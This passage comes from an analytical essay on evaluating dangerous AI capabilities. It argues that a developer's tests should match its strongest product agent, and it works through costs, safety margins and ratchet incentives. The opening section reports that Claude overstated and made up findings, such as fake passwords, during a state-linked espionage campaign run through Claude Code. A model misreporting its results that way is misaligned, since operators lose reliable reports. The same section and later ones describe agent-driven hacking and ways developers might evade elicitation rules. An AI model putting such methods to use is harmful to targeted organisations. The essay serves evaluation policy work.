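Besides these experiments, which show what attackers could build, there is one detailed account of what a capable group did build. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered the group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

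The group used Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group built a framework around Claude Code to divide each operation among several copies of Claude and track progress between sessions. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs. Anthropic describes the group's own development work as "integration rather than novel capabilities".

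A well-funded group that could have written its own agent started from Claude Code. This counts against a strong form of the objection, that serious attackers would ignore commercial agents and so testing with them is irrelevant. The product floor would at least have required testers to examine the software the group chose.

The campaign also supports the objection's main premise, since the group added its own framework to Claude Code. Like ARTEMIS, this framework puts a layer of management above a developer's coding agent. Nobody measured how Claude Code would have done in these operations without the framework, so the size of the gap between *p* and *a* in this campaign is unknown.

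Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its claims. ARTEMIS had a similar weakness, and five of its 11 reports with GPT-5 did not count as valid new findings. Experienced hackers can sort good results from bad ones more easily than beginners, which is another reason to compare the skills of testers and attackers as well as their software.

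One campaign is a small sample, and it is biased because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. A group running an open model in its own scaffold would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the case cannot show that most attackers begin with products.

### Adding a matched test and a safety margin

The premise that *p* ≤ *a* is also a reason to keep the floor. If the product's score reaches the threshold, the inability claim is false, whatever else an attacker might build. The objection shows that a developer who finds *p* < *T* has more work to do, because an attacker might still build something that reaches the threshold.

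Part of that work is a test matched to the attacker, which the EU's code of practice already requires alongside its rule about expected use. The developer lists how many people the attacker has, what they know, how long they can work and how much they can spend, then gives a red team more of each. The team should start with the best scaffold available, which may be the product agent, and be free to change it, replace it, or combine it with others as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did on Cybench.

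Even a good red team will miss something, so the developer also needs a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin allows for what it misses. In the invented example below, the threshold is 45.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Product agent | 30 |
| Red team after two weeks | 35 |
| Red team after four weeks | 37 |
| Red team after six weeks | 38 |

The gains are shrinking, and if each further fortnight added half as much as the one before, the team would gain only one more point in total. Suppose the developer allows one point for that, four for chance and six for better scaffolds that may appear before the next test, for a margin of 11 points. Adding this to the red team's score gives 49, which is above the threshold, so the developer cannot claim inability. If the developer had stopped at the product agent and added the same margin, it would have reached 41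 and claimed inability.

A developer relying on the product's score alone would need a margin that also covers the eight points the red team added, but it would not know about those points without a red team. Published results are a poor substitute because they vary so much. An allowance of 40% would have just covered the step from Codex to ARTEMIS and fallen far short on the Opus 4.6 kernel task. The Cybench scores showed that the gain can also differ greatly between two kinds of hacking with the same model and scaffolds, so the developer has to measure the gain on tasks like the dangerous ones.

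Neither device is enough for some attackers. No company can assemble a team that clearly outmatches the hackers of a large state, and a model that anyone can download has no fixed set of attackers. The inability claim may still be credible if the model scores far below the threshold. Otherwise the developer should drop it for those attackers and argue from its safeguards and security.

### When the minimum becomes the target

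A critic can accept all of this in principle and still doubt that it will happen. Red teams are expensive, and each point they add to a model's score makes it harder for the company to release the model. A written minimum gives the company a respectable place to stop. Under the performance version of the floor, testers might improve their evaluation scaffold until it matches the product and then stop. The rule Goemans and colleagues describe for the most demanding cases, to continue until returns diminish, is vaguer but sets no such stopping point.

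If Anthropic's standard setup for Opus 4.6 already met the product floor, a company that stopped there would have reported a speedup below 214-fold and never learned that the model could exceed 300-fold. Fixed rules in older industries had the same weakness, since companies could stop once they met the minimum. Safety cases were a response to that weakness, so it would be odd to build it into one.

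The weight of this objection depends on what developers would do without the rule. Suppose three companies test their models in scaffolds that reach 60%, 80% and 120% of their own products' scores. If a product floor leads all three to stop at exactly 100%, two test better than before and one tests worse. That may still be a bad result if the third company has the most dangerous model. Nobody appears to have measured whether minimum standards for elicitation lead developers to stop at the minimum. The CORE-Bench episode shows that scores below the product's, like those of the first two companies, are realistic.

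The wording of the rule can reduce the danger. It could say that a score from a scaffold weaker than the product is not acceptable evidence of inability, and that a score from an equally strong scaffold is acceptable only with evidence about the attacker. A company would then gain nothing by stopping at the floor, because matching the product would not be enough to support a claim of inability.

Reviewers can also ask for more than evidence that the testers matched the product. AISI recommends plotting scores against the amount of computation used, and a developer could also plot them against weeks of red-team work. If the curve is still rising at the end, a reviewer can see that the testers stopped too early, even if they had long since outperformed the product.

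## The cost of matching every product

A large developer ships several agents and updates them often. For each one, testers have to connect the agent to the dangerous tasks, fix the faults in that connection and run every task several times. The objection is that a duty to match every product multiplies this work and mostly produces duplicate results. A developer might also make room for the extra products by using fewer tasks or running each one fewer times, which would weaken the test.

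For Anthropic, "every product" could mean Claude Code, Claude Security, the Claude Agent SDK and any agents that only its own staff use. Each product also has versions. For their Cybench comparison, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to choose one release of Claude Code (2.1.87) and one of Codex.

### A formula for the cost

The cost of a test is roughly

products × tasks × attempts × cost per run + integration work,

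where a run is one attempt at one task in one product. The Cybench comparison supplies a price. One pass through its 33 exercises in Claude Code cost $5,122, or about $155 per run. At that price, a developer with four products that makes five attempts at each exercise pays 4 × 5 × $5,122 = $102,440, plus integration.

A cheaper plan is to run each product once and then run only the best one four more times. The first stage costs 4 × $5,122 = $20,488 and the second costs the same, for a total of $40,976.

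Using one price for all four products is a simplification. In the same comparison, with the same model and exercises, the three coding products cost very different amounts.

| Product | Input tokens | Cost of one pass | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.01 billion | $5,122 | 15 |
| Codex | 339 million | $1,713 | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | 193 million | $970 | 10 |

Five passes with all three would cost $39,025, about half of an estimate based on Claude Code's price. Much of the difference comes from how much the model writes. Its replies in Claude Code averaged about 1,390 tokens, nearly five times as many as in Mistral Vibe, and each reply became input for later turns.

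Testing also takes more time and tokens when the model fails more often. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four scaffolds side by side on each exercise and stopped when one of them found the flag. Solved exercises took 5.7 minutes on average, and unsolved ones 83.8. A model that lacks a dangerous ability fails most of the tasks and uses up its time or tokens on each, so a true claim of inability takes a lot of time or tokens to support.

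Longer tasks raise the cost further. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Claude Code used about a billion tokens to go through all 33 exercises. One attempt at a week-long task could therefore use as many.

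### The risk of picking the wrong product

The cheaper plan picks the best product from a single pass through 33 exercises, which is a noisy measurement. Suppose the model's true success rate is 45% in one product and 40% in another. If the results are independent, the weaker product scores higher about a third of the time. The developer would then spend the rest of its budget on the wrong product and report a score about five points too low.

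Large mistakes are much less likely. If the true rates are 45% and 25%, the developer picks the wrong product only about 4% of the time. With two products, the loss from wrong choices averages about two percentage points at most, which a safety margin can cover. The risk grows with the number of products, and a developer worried about it could advance the best two to the second stage. That would take 12 passes and cost $61,464.

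Choosing the top score also creates an error in the other direction. If the model's true rate is 40% in all four products, the best of the four first-pass scores will average about 49% by chance. Leaving the first pass out of the final result removes this bias.

Testers make a similar mistake when they choose prompts or settings on the same tasks that they use for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploring, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. With 33 exercises, that would leave only seven to ten for the final score, too few to measure much. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.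 The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. It wrote the guidance for simpler tests than agent evaluations, but it expects many of the practices to carry over.

### What the published costs show

On CORE-Bench, the developer's product, Claude Code, cost less to run than the evaluators' own scaffolds. Running the 45 tasks once with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for CORE-Agent and $127 for a general-purpose scaffold, and the model scored lower in both. If the evaluators had used Claude Code from the start, they would have spent less and measured the model's capability correctly.

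The same test cost $332 in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, mostly because Anthropic charged three times as much per token for that model. At the newer model's prices, the run would have cost about $111. A CORE-Bench task in Claude Code cost about $2 with Opus 4.5, while a Cybench exercise cost about 80 times as much with a different model, so a developer can't estimate the cost of matching its products without knowing the tasks.

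The trend in prices supports the objection. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by the token prices of the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. But the price of running the best model available rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. In one of the paper's examples, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a small gain in performance needs a hundred times as much of it, so the total cost rises tenfold.

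A developer testing a new model pays the rising price. If the $102,440 test followed the same trend, it would cost between about $307,000 and $1.8 million a year later. That range is too wide to budget for, and the evidence behind it does not cover long agent tests. Gundlach and colleagues studied science questions, competition mathematics and programming. They had only 21 price points for programming, where the average cost stayed roughly flat.

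Large developers can afford these sums. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the company's site, puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. The four-product test would add 0.1 to 0.2% to that, and even $1.8 million would add less than 4%. A developer also pays less than the list price to run its own models. It has to pay for some capability test anyway, so the floor adds only the cost of the extra runs.

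### Engineers' time and release deadlines

The integration term in the formula is harder to estimate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. A scaffold could also fail without warning and lower the score. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from the interface to its o3 and o4-mini models, and the team found a serious fault in another only after paying for a large set of runs.

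Product agents bring their own difficulties because their developers did not build them for other people's tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to patch Claude Code to change its login, stop it sending usage data and redirect its requests through their own server. They logged 2,554 errors in Claude Code and 287 in Codex. Some may be the model's ordinary mistakes and others faults in the connection, and a tester has to read the logs to tell which. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that agent tests depend on many pieces of software, so bugs can occur in many places.

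METR treats every such bug as a spurious failure that testers must correct. Its examples include agent code that cuts off the task instructions, a time limit that ends a run too soon, and a test environment more restrictive than the testers intended. METR also tells testers to read every final run that fell short of the best possible result and write down why. If the model fails 18 of 33 exercises on each pass, the full four-product plan produces 360 failed runs. At 15 minutes each, reading them takes 90 hours. The smaller plan produces 144 failed runs, which take 36 hours to read.

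Much of this work only has to be done once, at the start. Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that accepts any scaffold with a simple standard interface, which cut the setup time for a benchmark from weeks to hours. A developer with similar software would need a lot of work to connect its first product but much less to connect its fourth. It may have done part of the work already, since developers test their own products before release. For example, OpenAI ran Astra in Codex for its hacking tests, and Anthropic measured refusals in Claude Code. The dangerous tasks would still need secure test environments.

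Running tests in parallel makes computer time less of an obstacle to meeting a release date. Twenty passes at Claude Code's pace would take 536 hours, or about 22 days, if testers ran them one after another. Kapoor and colleagues reduced weeks of work to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Debugging is harder to speed up because a fault may appear only after the first results come in, and a team with a week left may be tempted to leave it unfixed.

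The cost of retesting after updates is a stronger part of the objection. A developer that updated a product every week and repeated the full test each time would spend more than $5 million a year. But most updates are small. AISI lists the changes it considers reasons to retest, including new tools, longer context windows and the release of new agent frameworks. A developer could test one fixed version, rerun a few tasks after ordinary updates, and repeat the full test only when the results of those tasks or a change on AISI's list suggests that the agent has become much stronger.

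### Outside evaluators and small developers

The same cost is much harder for a university group or a nonprofit to bear. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks and nine models. Hugging Face's article estimates that eight repetitions would raise this to about $320,000, and argues that money now limits academics, government institutes and journalists before technical ability does. If only developers can afford reliable tests, nobody else can check their claims. The International Network leaves open what an evaluator with few resources should do first.

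An outside evaluator can still be useful without matching every product. One cheap scaffold may be enough to refute a claim that the model lacks an ability, and if it isn't, the evaluator can publish the score with a list of the products it did not try. Whoever claims that the model lacks the ability, usually the developer, is responsible for ruling out the stronger products. The developer can also lower the cost for outsiders by sharing its working connection to each product and paying for the runs.

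A small developer has fewer products to match, so its bill is smaller. In the Cybench example, a company with a single agent would pay $25,610 for five passes, which could still be a serious expense for a start-up. If its model is far too weak for the task in any scaffold, the exception for very weak models applies and the company can skip most of the runs. If the model is close to the danger threshold, a weak test would not give the company a sound basis for an inability claim, even if it could not afford a stronger one.

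### Leaving products out

The case for the floor does not require a test in every product. Under the performance version, the test score has to match the highest score among the products, so testers can leave out any product that is weaker than another on the dangerous tasks. They need only enough evidence to show which products are weaker.

METR requires testers to use their best scaffold, but they don't have to run every version if they explain why the ones they chose should score highest. METR's example of a good reason is that the chosen versions did best on a relevant benchmark. Results on an office-work benchmark would be a poor reason for choosing a scaffold for hacking tests. Two products that use the same scaffold behind different interfaces need only one test if their tools and limits are also the same.

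The Cybench results suggest that leaving products out reduces the number of exercises solved only slightly. Codex solved 15 exercises. Claude Code solved one that Codex had missed, and Mistral Vibe solved one that neither of the others had. A customer with access to all three could switch between them and solve 17. Running the two extra products cost $6,092, and the testers could have run Codex three more times for less. Those extra runs might have solved the same two exercises, since each product had only one attempt at each exercise.

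Testers can also make the first stage smaller. According to Hugging Face's article, choosing tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70% of the time cuts the cost of ranking agents by a factor of two to three and a half without changing the order much. This helps testers choose a product, but they shouldn't use the same selection for the final score, because it leaves out the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that show whether a model is dangerous.

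For the second stage, AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends repeated runs once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. Those tests covered mathematics, science questions and writing, where each run is short, and a developer that planned only five attempts would save less. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since the purpose of the test may be to find one rare success.

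The tool reduces the number of attempts but not their length. Limiting the tokens or steps in each attempt would also save money, but AISI found that such limits can hide what an agent is able to do.

### How AISI organises its experiments

A developer that leaves products out needs a record of how it chose. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist for elicitation work. AISI's researchers first establish a baseline, plan their analysis, and run a small pilot study. They keep the tasks used to improve the agent out of the final test. They then look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might raise the score. They report the results in a common format, including the changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

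In a comparison of products, the baseline would be the score in the evaluation scaffold. The pilot would run each product on a few harmless tasks that need similar skills. Testers would find a broken login or missing tool during the pilot, at $2 or $155 a run, before the developer had paid for hundreds of runs. They would then fix the connections, run the first stage, choose a product and run the final test on tasks they had set aside. If Mistral Vibe did badly in one round, the next team could cite that record as a reason to leave it out until it or the model changed.

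AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. A few dozen pilot runs are little work for a gain of that size. The protocol does not specify how many scaffolds are enough, so the developer still has to justify the number it chooses.

### The cheapest version to meet and to check

For a developer with one product, the identity version is the easiest to meet, because the test runs the product itself and nobody has to build or maintain a second scaffold. It is also the easiest to check, because a reviewer can look up the version number, settings and token budget in the run records. For a developer with many products, it is the most wasteful version if it requires a full test in each.

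The component version saves little work, because engineers still have to copy the product's tools, context handling and helper agents, and revise the copy whenever the product changes. Someone also has to judge whether the copy is equivalent to the original, though this takes no extra runs.

The performance version can be very expensive for a developer that insists on its own scaffold. Detecting a 10-point gap takes roughly 390 runs per scaffold. At $155 a run, the two scaffolds would cost about $121,000, more than the cost of five passes with all four products. At the CORE-Bench prices, they would cost about $2,200. Detecting a gap as wide as the one between CORE-Agent and Claude Code would take about 30 runs per scaffold.

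A developer can avoid that comparison by using its strongest product as the evaluation scaffold, with the safeguards off. The test score is then the product's score, which satisfies the identity version for that product and the performance version for all of them. This approach takes the least work for a developer with several products, but the reviewer must check a list of the products left out and the pilot scores that justified leaving them out, as well as the run records.

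## The incentive to ship weaker products

If a developer's dangerous-capability tests must elicit at least as much capability as its strongest product does, each improvement to the product raises the standard for the tests. A critic can object that this penalises good engineering.

1. When a developer improves its product agent, the product floor requires a stronger test.
2. A stronger test is more likely to find that the model has crossed a danger threshold.
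3. Crossing a threshold is expensive for the developer.
4. The rule therefore works like a tax on product quality, and some developers will avoid the tax by selling weaker agents.

Shipping weaker products would give customers worse software without making the model any less capable. An attacker could still write the scaffold that the developer had decided not to sell.

### The size of the incentive

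Let *q* be the strength of the product agent on the dangerous tasks, measured with a model the developer already has. Let chance(*q*) be the probability that the developer's next model will cross the threshold when testers match that agent, and let *C* be the cost of crossing. The developer chooses *q* to make

profit(*q*) − chance(*q*) × *C*

as large as possible. Without the second term, it would keep improving the agent for as long as improvements added to profit. With it, the developer stops sooner, at the point where the next improvement would add as much to the expected cost of crossing as to profit.

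Suppose an upgrade raises the chance of crossing from 10% to 15%, and the cost of crossing, *C*, is $400 million. The expected cost rises from $40 million to $60 million, so the upgrade has to earn at least $20 million to be worth releasing. The developer would hold back an upgrade that would earn $15 million. It would release one that would earn $100 million unless *C* exceeded $2 billion. These figures are invented, but they show that the rule discourages small improvements much more than large ones.

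The example assumes that the product determines how strong the test is. If the testers' own scaffold is already stronger, the upgrade doesn't change the result. In the table below, the old agent has a strength of 40 and the upgrade has a strength of 50, and each extra point of test strength adds half a percentage point to the chance of crossing.

| Strength of the testers' own scaffold | Chance of crossing with old agent | Chance with upgrade | Expected cost of upgrading |
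|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | $20 million |
| 46 | 13% | 15% | $8 million |
| 55 | 17.5% | 17.5% | None |

The incentive to hold back an upgrade therefore affects only developers whose tests would otherwise be weaker than their products. Without the floor, those developers have an easier way to save money. A company could sell the agent with a strength of 50 but test in the scaffold with a strength of 30, where the chance of crossing is only 5%, and save $40 million in expected costs without losing any customers. Under the floor, it can lower the chance of crossing only by making its product worse, which its customers would notice.

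### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true only of some upgrades. A more capable model scores higher in almost any scaffold, so the floor gives a developer little extra reason not to improve the model. Changes to the scaffold matter only if they help with the dangerous tasks. For example, a developer could improve a tool for checking patches without having to strengthen its hacking tests.

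Upgrading a scaffold may also help less when it is already good. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises with a scaffold's complexity, but with diminishing returns. Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, reportedly solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Another project's automatically developed scaffold, which started from little more than a command line, solved 71.9%. *Harness Engineering* presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and two results from separate projects cannot show how much complexity adds for a given model. Moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added 36 points on CORE-Bench, so a developer cannot count on the gains being small.

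The second premise leaves out safety margins. Suppose the threshold is 50. In a weak scaffold the model scores 30, and reviewers add a margin of 25 points for what the test may have missed. The total is 55, so the developer cannot claim the model lacks the capability. In a stronger scaffold the model scores 38, but the margin is only 8, so the total is 46 and the developer can make the claim. If reviewers require larger margins when tests are weak, a better product can help a developer pass. The premise is much more plausible where reviewers look only at the raw score.

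Crossing a threshold costs a developer money, but the developer may still be able to sell the model. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards after it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. In such a case, the cost *C* consists of the safeguards, the delay, and the customers who leave because of the restrictions. *C* is lower for a company that has already built strong safeguards for another model. Once a model has crossed a threshold, further upgrades cannot make it cross the same one again. The incentive is strongest when a model is close to the threshold, where a weak test is also most likely to produce a false claim.

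Part of this burden reflects a real danger. If a new agent lets a model do something harmful that it could not do in the old one, releasing the upgrade gives that ability to people who could not have built the agent themselves. A developer that holds the upgrade back, or adds safeguards first, is responding sensibly. The objection is more convincing for upgrades that attackers could easily have written themselves, because holding those back makes nobody safer.

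The conclusion is a prediction about how companies will behave. Confirming it would require evidence that a developer had a better agent ready and withheld it to keep a test score down. A restricted product is not enough evidence, because developers may restrict access for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, limits access to Mythos because the model is so capable, and it publishes the scores that show this.

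### Cheaper ways around the rule

A developer that wanted to avoid the tax would rarely need to give up an upgrade permanently. It could finish the tests with the old agent and release the new one six weeks later. If the upgrade earns $100 million a year, the delay costs about $11.5 million, less than the $20 million in the example. Abandoning the upgrade would cost the full $100 million every year, so the developer would never do that. Late release is therefore a more realistic worry than permanently weaker products.

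Reviewers can make it harder for a developer to lower the standard by shipping weaker products. They can count agents that the developer plans to release, as the EU's code of practice does, and require a new test after a large upgrade. Shipping a weaker product would then gain the developer only a delay. The developer might still split a large upgrade into several that are each too small to require a full test, so reviewers should compare the current agent with the last one tested, not with the previous version.

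A developer could also keep its best agent for its own staff and sell a simpler one. It would lose sales but keep the benefit to its research. The product floor counts internal agents, so this would evade the rule only if reviewers did not know about them. A reviewer could ask for records of which agents staff had used in recent months and how each performed on an ordinary benchmark. To follow the rule honestly and still test in a weak scaffold, the developer would have to take the best agent away from its own engineers, which would slow its work on the next model.

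Deciding what counts as an internal agent is harder. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff used the experimental scaffold from the Opus 4.6 kernel task for everyday work. If one researcher's experiment raised the minimum for every later test, researchers would have a reason not to run such experiments. A sensible rule might count only agents that staff use regularly, and rely on METR's separate requirement that testers use the best scaffold they have.

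Another way around the rule is to leave advanced scaffolds to other companies. A developer could sell access to its model with a plain agent, while a partner sold an elaborate agent that ran on the same model. Customers would have as much capability as if the developer had built the elaborate agent itself. The developer would lose some revenue from agents but would still charge for every token. Appendix 3.2 of the EU code partly addresses this problem because it also takes other companies' systems into account.

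If the rule were read literally, the floor would not apply to a company that sells only access to its model and whose staff use no agents, because there would be no product to match. But the case for the floor depends on what ordinary users can run on the day of release, and those users can connect the model to an open-source agent such as OpenCode. The argument that a weaker test cannot show that a model is unable to do something applies to OpenCode as much as to Claude Code. A rule that ignored other companies' agents would also give developers a reason to leave the agent business.

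### Targets that rise with performance

Economists have studied a similar problem in factories. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the practice of basing future targets partly on current performance, which he called an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager who does well earns more now but gets a harder target later.

Suppose a factory has a target of 100 machines and earns a bonus of $1,000 for each machine above it. Next year's target will equal this year's output. If the factory makes 120 machines in both years, it earns $20,000 in the first year and nothing in the second. If it makes 100 and then 120, it earns the same $20,000 but makes the extra effort only once, so the manager has a good reason to hold back in the first year.

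Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modeled a planner who sees a factory's output but not whether the factory is efficient or inefficient. If an efficient factory reveals its efficiency by producing a lot in the first period, the planner can set terms for the second that leave it no surplus. The factory may therefore produce less to pass for an inefficient one, which is called the ratchet effect. Freixas and colleagues assumed that the planner could not bind itself to future terms, which they considered more realistic than a fixed rule for revising targets.

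The product floor resembles both versions. Developers know in advance how a product will affect the next test, as factories do under a fixed rule, and they know better than reviewers how strong their unreleased agents are. A developer with an excellent agent may want to make it seem ordinary.

But a factory with a higher target has to work harder every year. A developer with a higher floor already owns the software it needs, so its only extra work is connecting that software to the tests. It fears the test results, so its burden depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be. A developer whose model is far below every threshold has almost nothing to lose by improving its agent.

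The evidence from companies is also mixed. *The Ratchet Effect*, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised targets after good performance. But the new targets seemed less difficult, and the study rejected the hypothesis of a ratchet effect. Targets can rise without becoming harder to meet if the ability to meet them also rises. The floor is designed to work this way, though crossing a threshold would still be burdensome.

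*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial without labour market competition and nearly disappeared with it. The result is encouraging but does not transfer directly, because competition between employers gives a worker somewhere else to go, while a developer cannot easily choose a different regulator. Developers do compete for customers, so selling a weaker product costs developers more, but this pressure differs from the one in the experiments.

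### Best available technology

American pollution law offers another parallel. Much of it requires a plant to install the best control technology available, unless the cost would shut down the plant or its industry. Ackerman and Stewart criticised this approach in *Reforming Environmental Law* in 1985, and again in 1988. They argued that it penalises new plants and products, because regulators set stricter limits for them and put them through long approval proceedings. More profitable industries also face stricter rules, since they can afford to do more.

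The product floor has a similar bias. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but one sells a strong agent and the other a weak one. The first has to meet a higher minimum because its product team did better work. Its model may be more dangerous in customers' hands at release, which justifies some of the difference. But a skilled attacker could get the same results from either model, so the two developers should meet the same standard when assessing the risk from such an attacker.

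Ackerman and Stewart also argued that technology rules give companies little reason to invent better controls and may even discourage them from doing so. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about cost. Of the twelve air pollution studies they reviewed, seven found that traditional rules cost more than four times as much as the cheapest solution. But Ackerman and Stewart acknowledged that such estimates came from static models, which left out any effect on innovation. They also cited a more optimistic view of innovation under these rules, in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985).

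Ashford and colleagues distinguish innovation from diffusion, the widespread adoption of existing technology. The product floor requires only diffusion, from a company's product team to its testers. Even Ackerman and Stewart accept that technology rules can spread established methods.

Their alternative was to let companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Companies would then pay for the pollution they caused, and regulators would no longer have to decide which equipment each industry should use. AI testing could similarly use a standard based on possible harm, which would treat two equally dangerous models alike, whatever products their developers sold. The trading does not carry over, because although one plant can offset another's smoke, a developer whose model can help build a biological weapon does not reduce that danger by paying a rival whose model can't.

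### A company's own rules in court

The closest legal version of the objection dates from 1898, when the Minnesota Supreme Court heard *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co*. A streetcar had struck a man as he crossed the tracks, and the trial court had let the jury see the railway's internal rules for its employees. Justice Mitchell held that this was a mistake. If a company's rules counted as an admission of what reasonable care required, he reasoned, the most careful companies would be worst off, and they would do better to have no rules at all.

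The Indiana Supreme Court took a slightly different position in 2002. A customer had slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden section of a Wal-Mart, and the trial judge told the jury that breaches of the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. The jury awarded her $420,000 after a deduction for her share of the fault. Boehm (2002), in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*, reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the manual, though admissible as evidence, could not set the standard. Wal-Mart might have written stricter rules than ordinary care required, for example to keep the store attractive. Boehm thought that keeping such rules from becoming the legal standard would encourage companies to follow best practices.

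A later Indiana decision applied the same reasoning to a school's handling of a medical emergency. According to Indiana Courts (2010), the jury instruction had allowed jurors to find the school negligent simply for not having formed a first-aid team, for instance.

A developer could argue along the same lines that building better agents than its competitors should not subject it to stricter tests. But a store manual records how careful a company wants its staff to be, and a stricter one does not make the floor more slippery. A stronger product agent does change what customers can do with the model, so its score on dangerous tasks, unlike the manual, is evidence about the risk itself.

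The courts also had an outside standard to fall back on, because a jury can ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Capability elicitation has no equally settled standard. Without the product floor, a reviewer might have little to compare a developer's tests with except the developer's own account of them.

The Indiana ruling does support one limit on the floor. Boehm noted that a company's belief that it is acting reasonably is no defence if its conduct falls below ordinary care. Similarly, a developer with a poor agent should not be able to defend a poor test by showing that it matches the agent.

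Mitchell also compared the use of internal rules to treating repairs after an accident as proof of an earlier fault, a practice most courts had by then rejected. Reviewers could follow those courts when they judge elicitation. If a developer finds a stronger scaffold after a release and reports the new score, reviewers should require the developer to correct its inability claim. They should not treat the discovery as proof that the first test was careless, because that would give the developer a reason to stop looking.

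### Setting the minimum from outside the company

Regulators could weaken the link between a developer's product and its test by setting the minimum at the level of the best publicly available agent from any company. Suppose three developers sell agents with strengths of 40, 50 and 60. Under the ordinary product floor, each has to match its own agent in testing. With a shared minimum, all three have to reach 60, so the second can improve its agent from 50 to 55 without raising the standard its tests must meet. A company that sells only model access also has to reach 60.

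The market leader would still have an incentive to ship a weaker product, since raising its agent from 60 to 65 would make its own test stronger. But its competitors would face the same increase, so the upgrade would not put it at a disadvantage in testing. Regulators could also limit updates to the reference to twice a year, which would give developers time to prepare and prevent a single release from immediately changing the requirement.

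A shared agent may suit some models badly, as Claude Code did in *kw-bench*, so testers might have to adapt it or choose the best of several. A developer may also be reluctant to run an unreleased model in a competitor's software, although it can inspect an open-source agent such as Codex before using it.

Agents often work best with their own developer's models, so the shared minimum cannot safely replace the developer's own product as the standard. If a model scores 70 in its developer's agent and 60 in the reference agent, customers can get 70, and the developer should have to match that score. This restores some of the incentive to weaken the product, but only for developers whose agents outperform the reference agent when running their own models.

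Regulators could instead set the strength of the test according to the attacker's skill and resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's policy that bases elicitation effort on the resources available to the actors in its threat models. The policy lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, multi-agent setups and the most useful tools. The paper scores the policy 75% for justifying its elicitation methods by attackers' resources, and recommends more detail on the resources the developer assumes attackers have and the compute it used for fine-tuning.

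This approach largely removes the incentive when the attackers are government hackers who could build a better agent than any on sale. The test has to use a better agent than the product anyway, so the developer gains nothing by weakening the product. When the attacker is an amateur who relies mainly on commercial software, a better product still requires a stronger test. A developer that sells a weaker agent lowers its test score, but it also reduces what the amateur can do.
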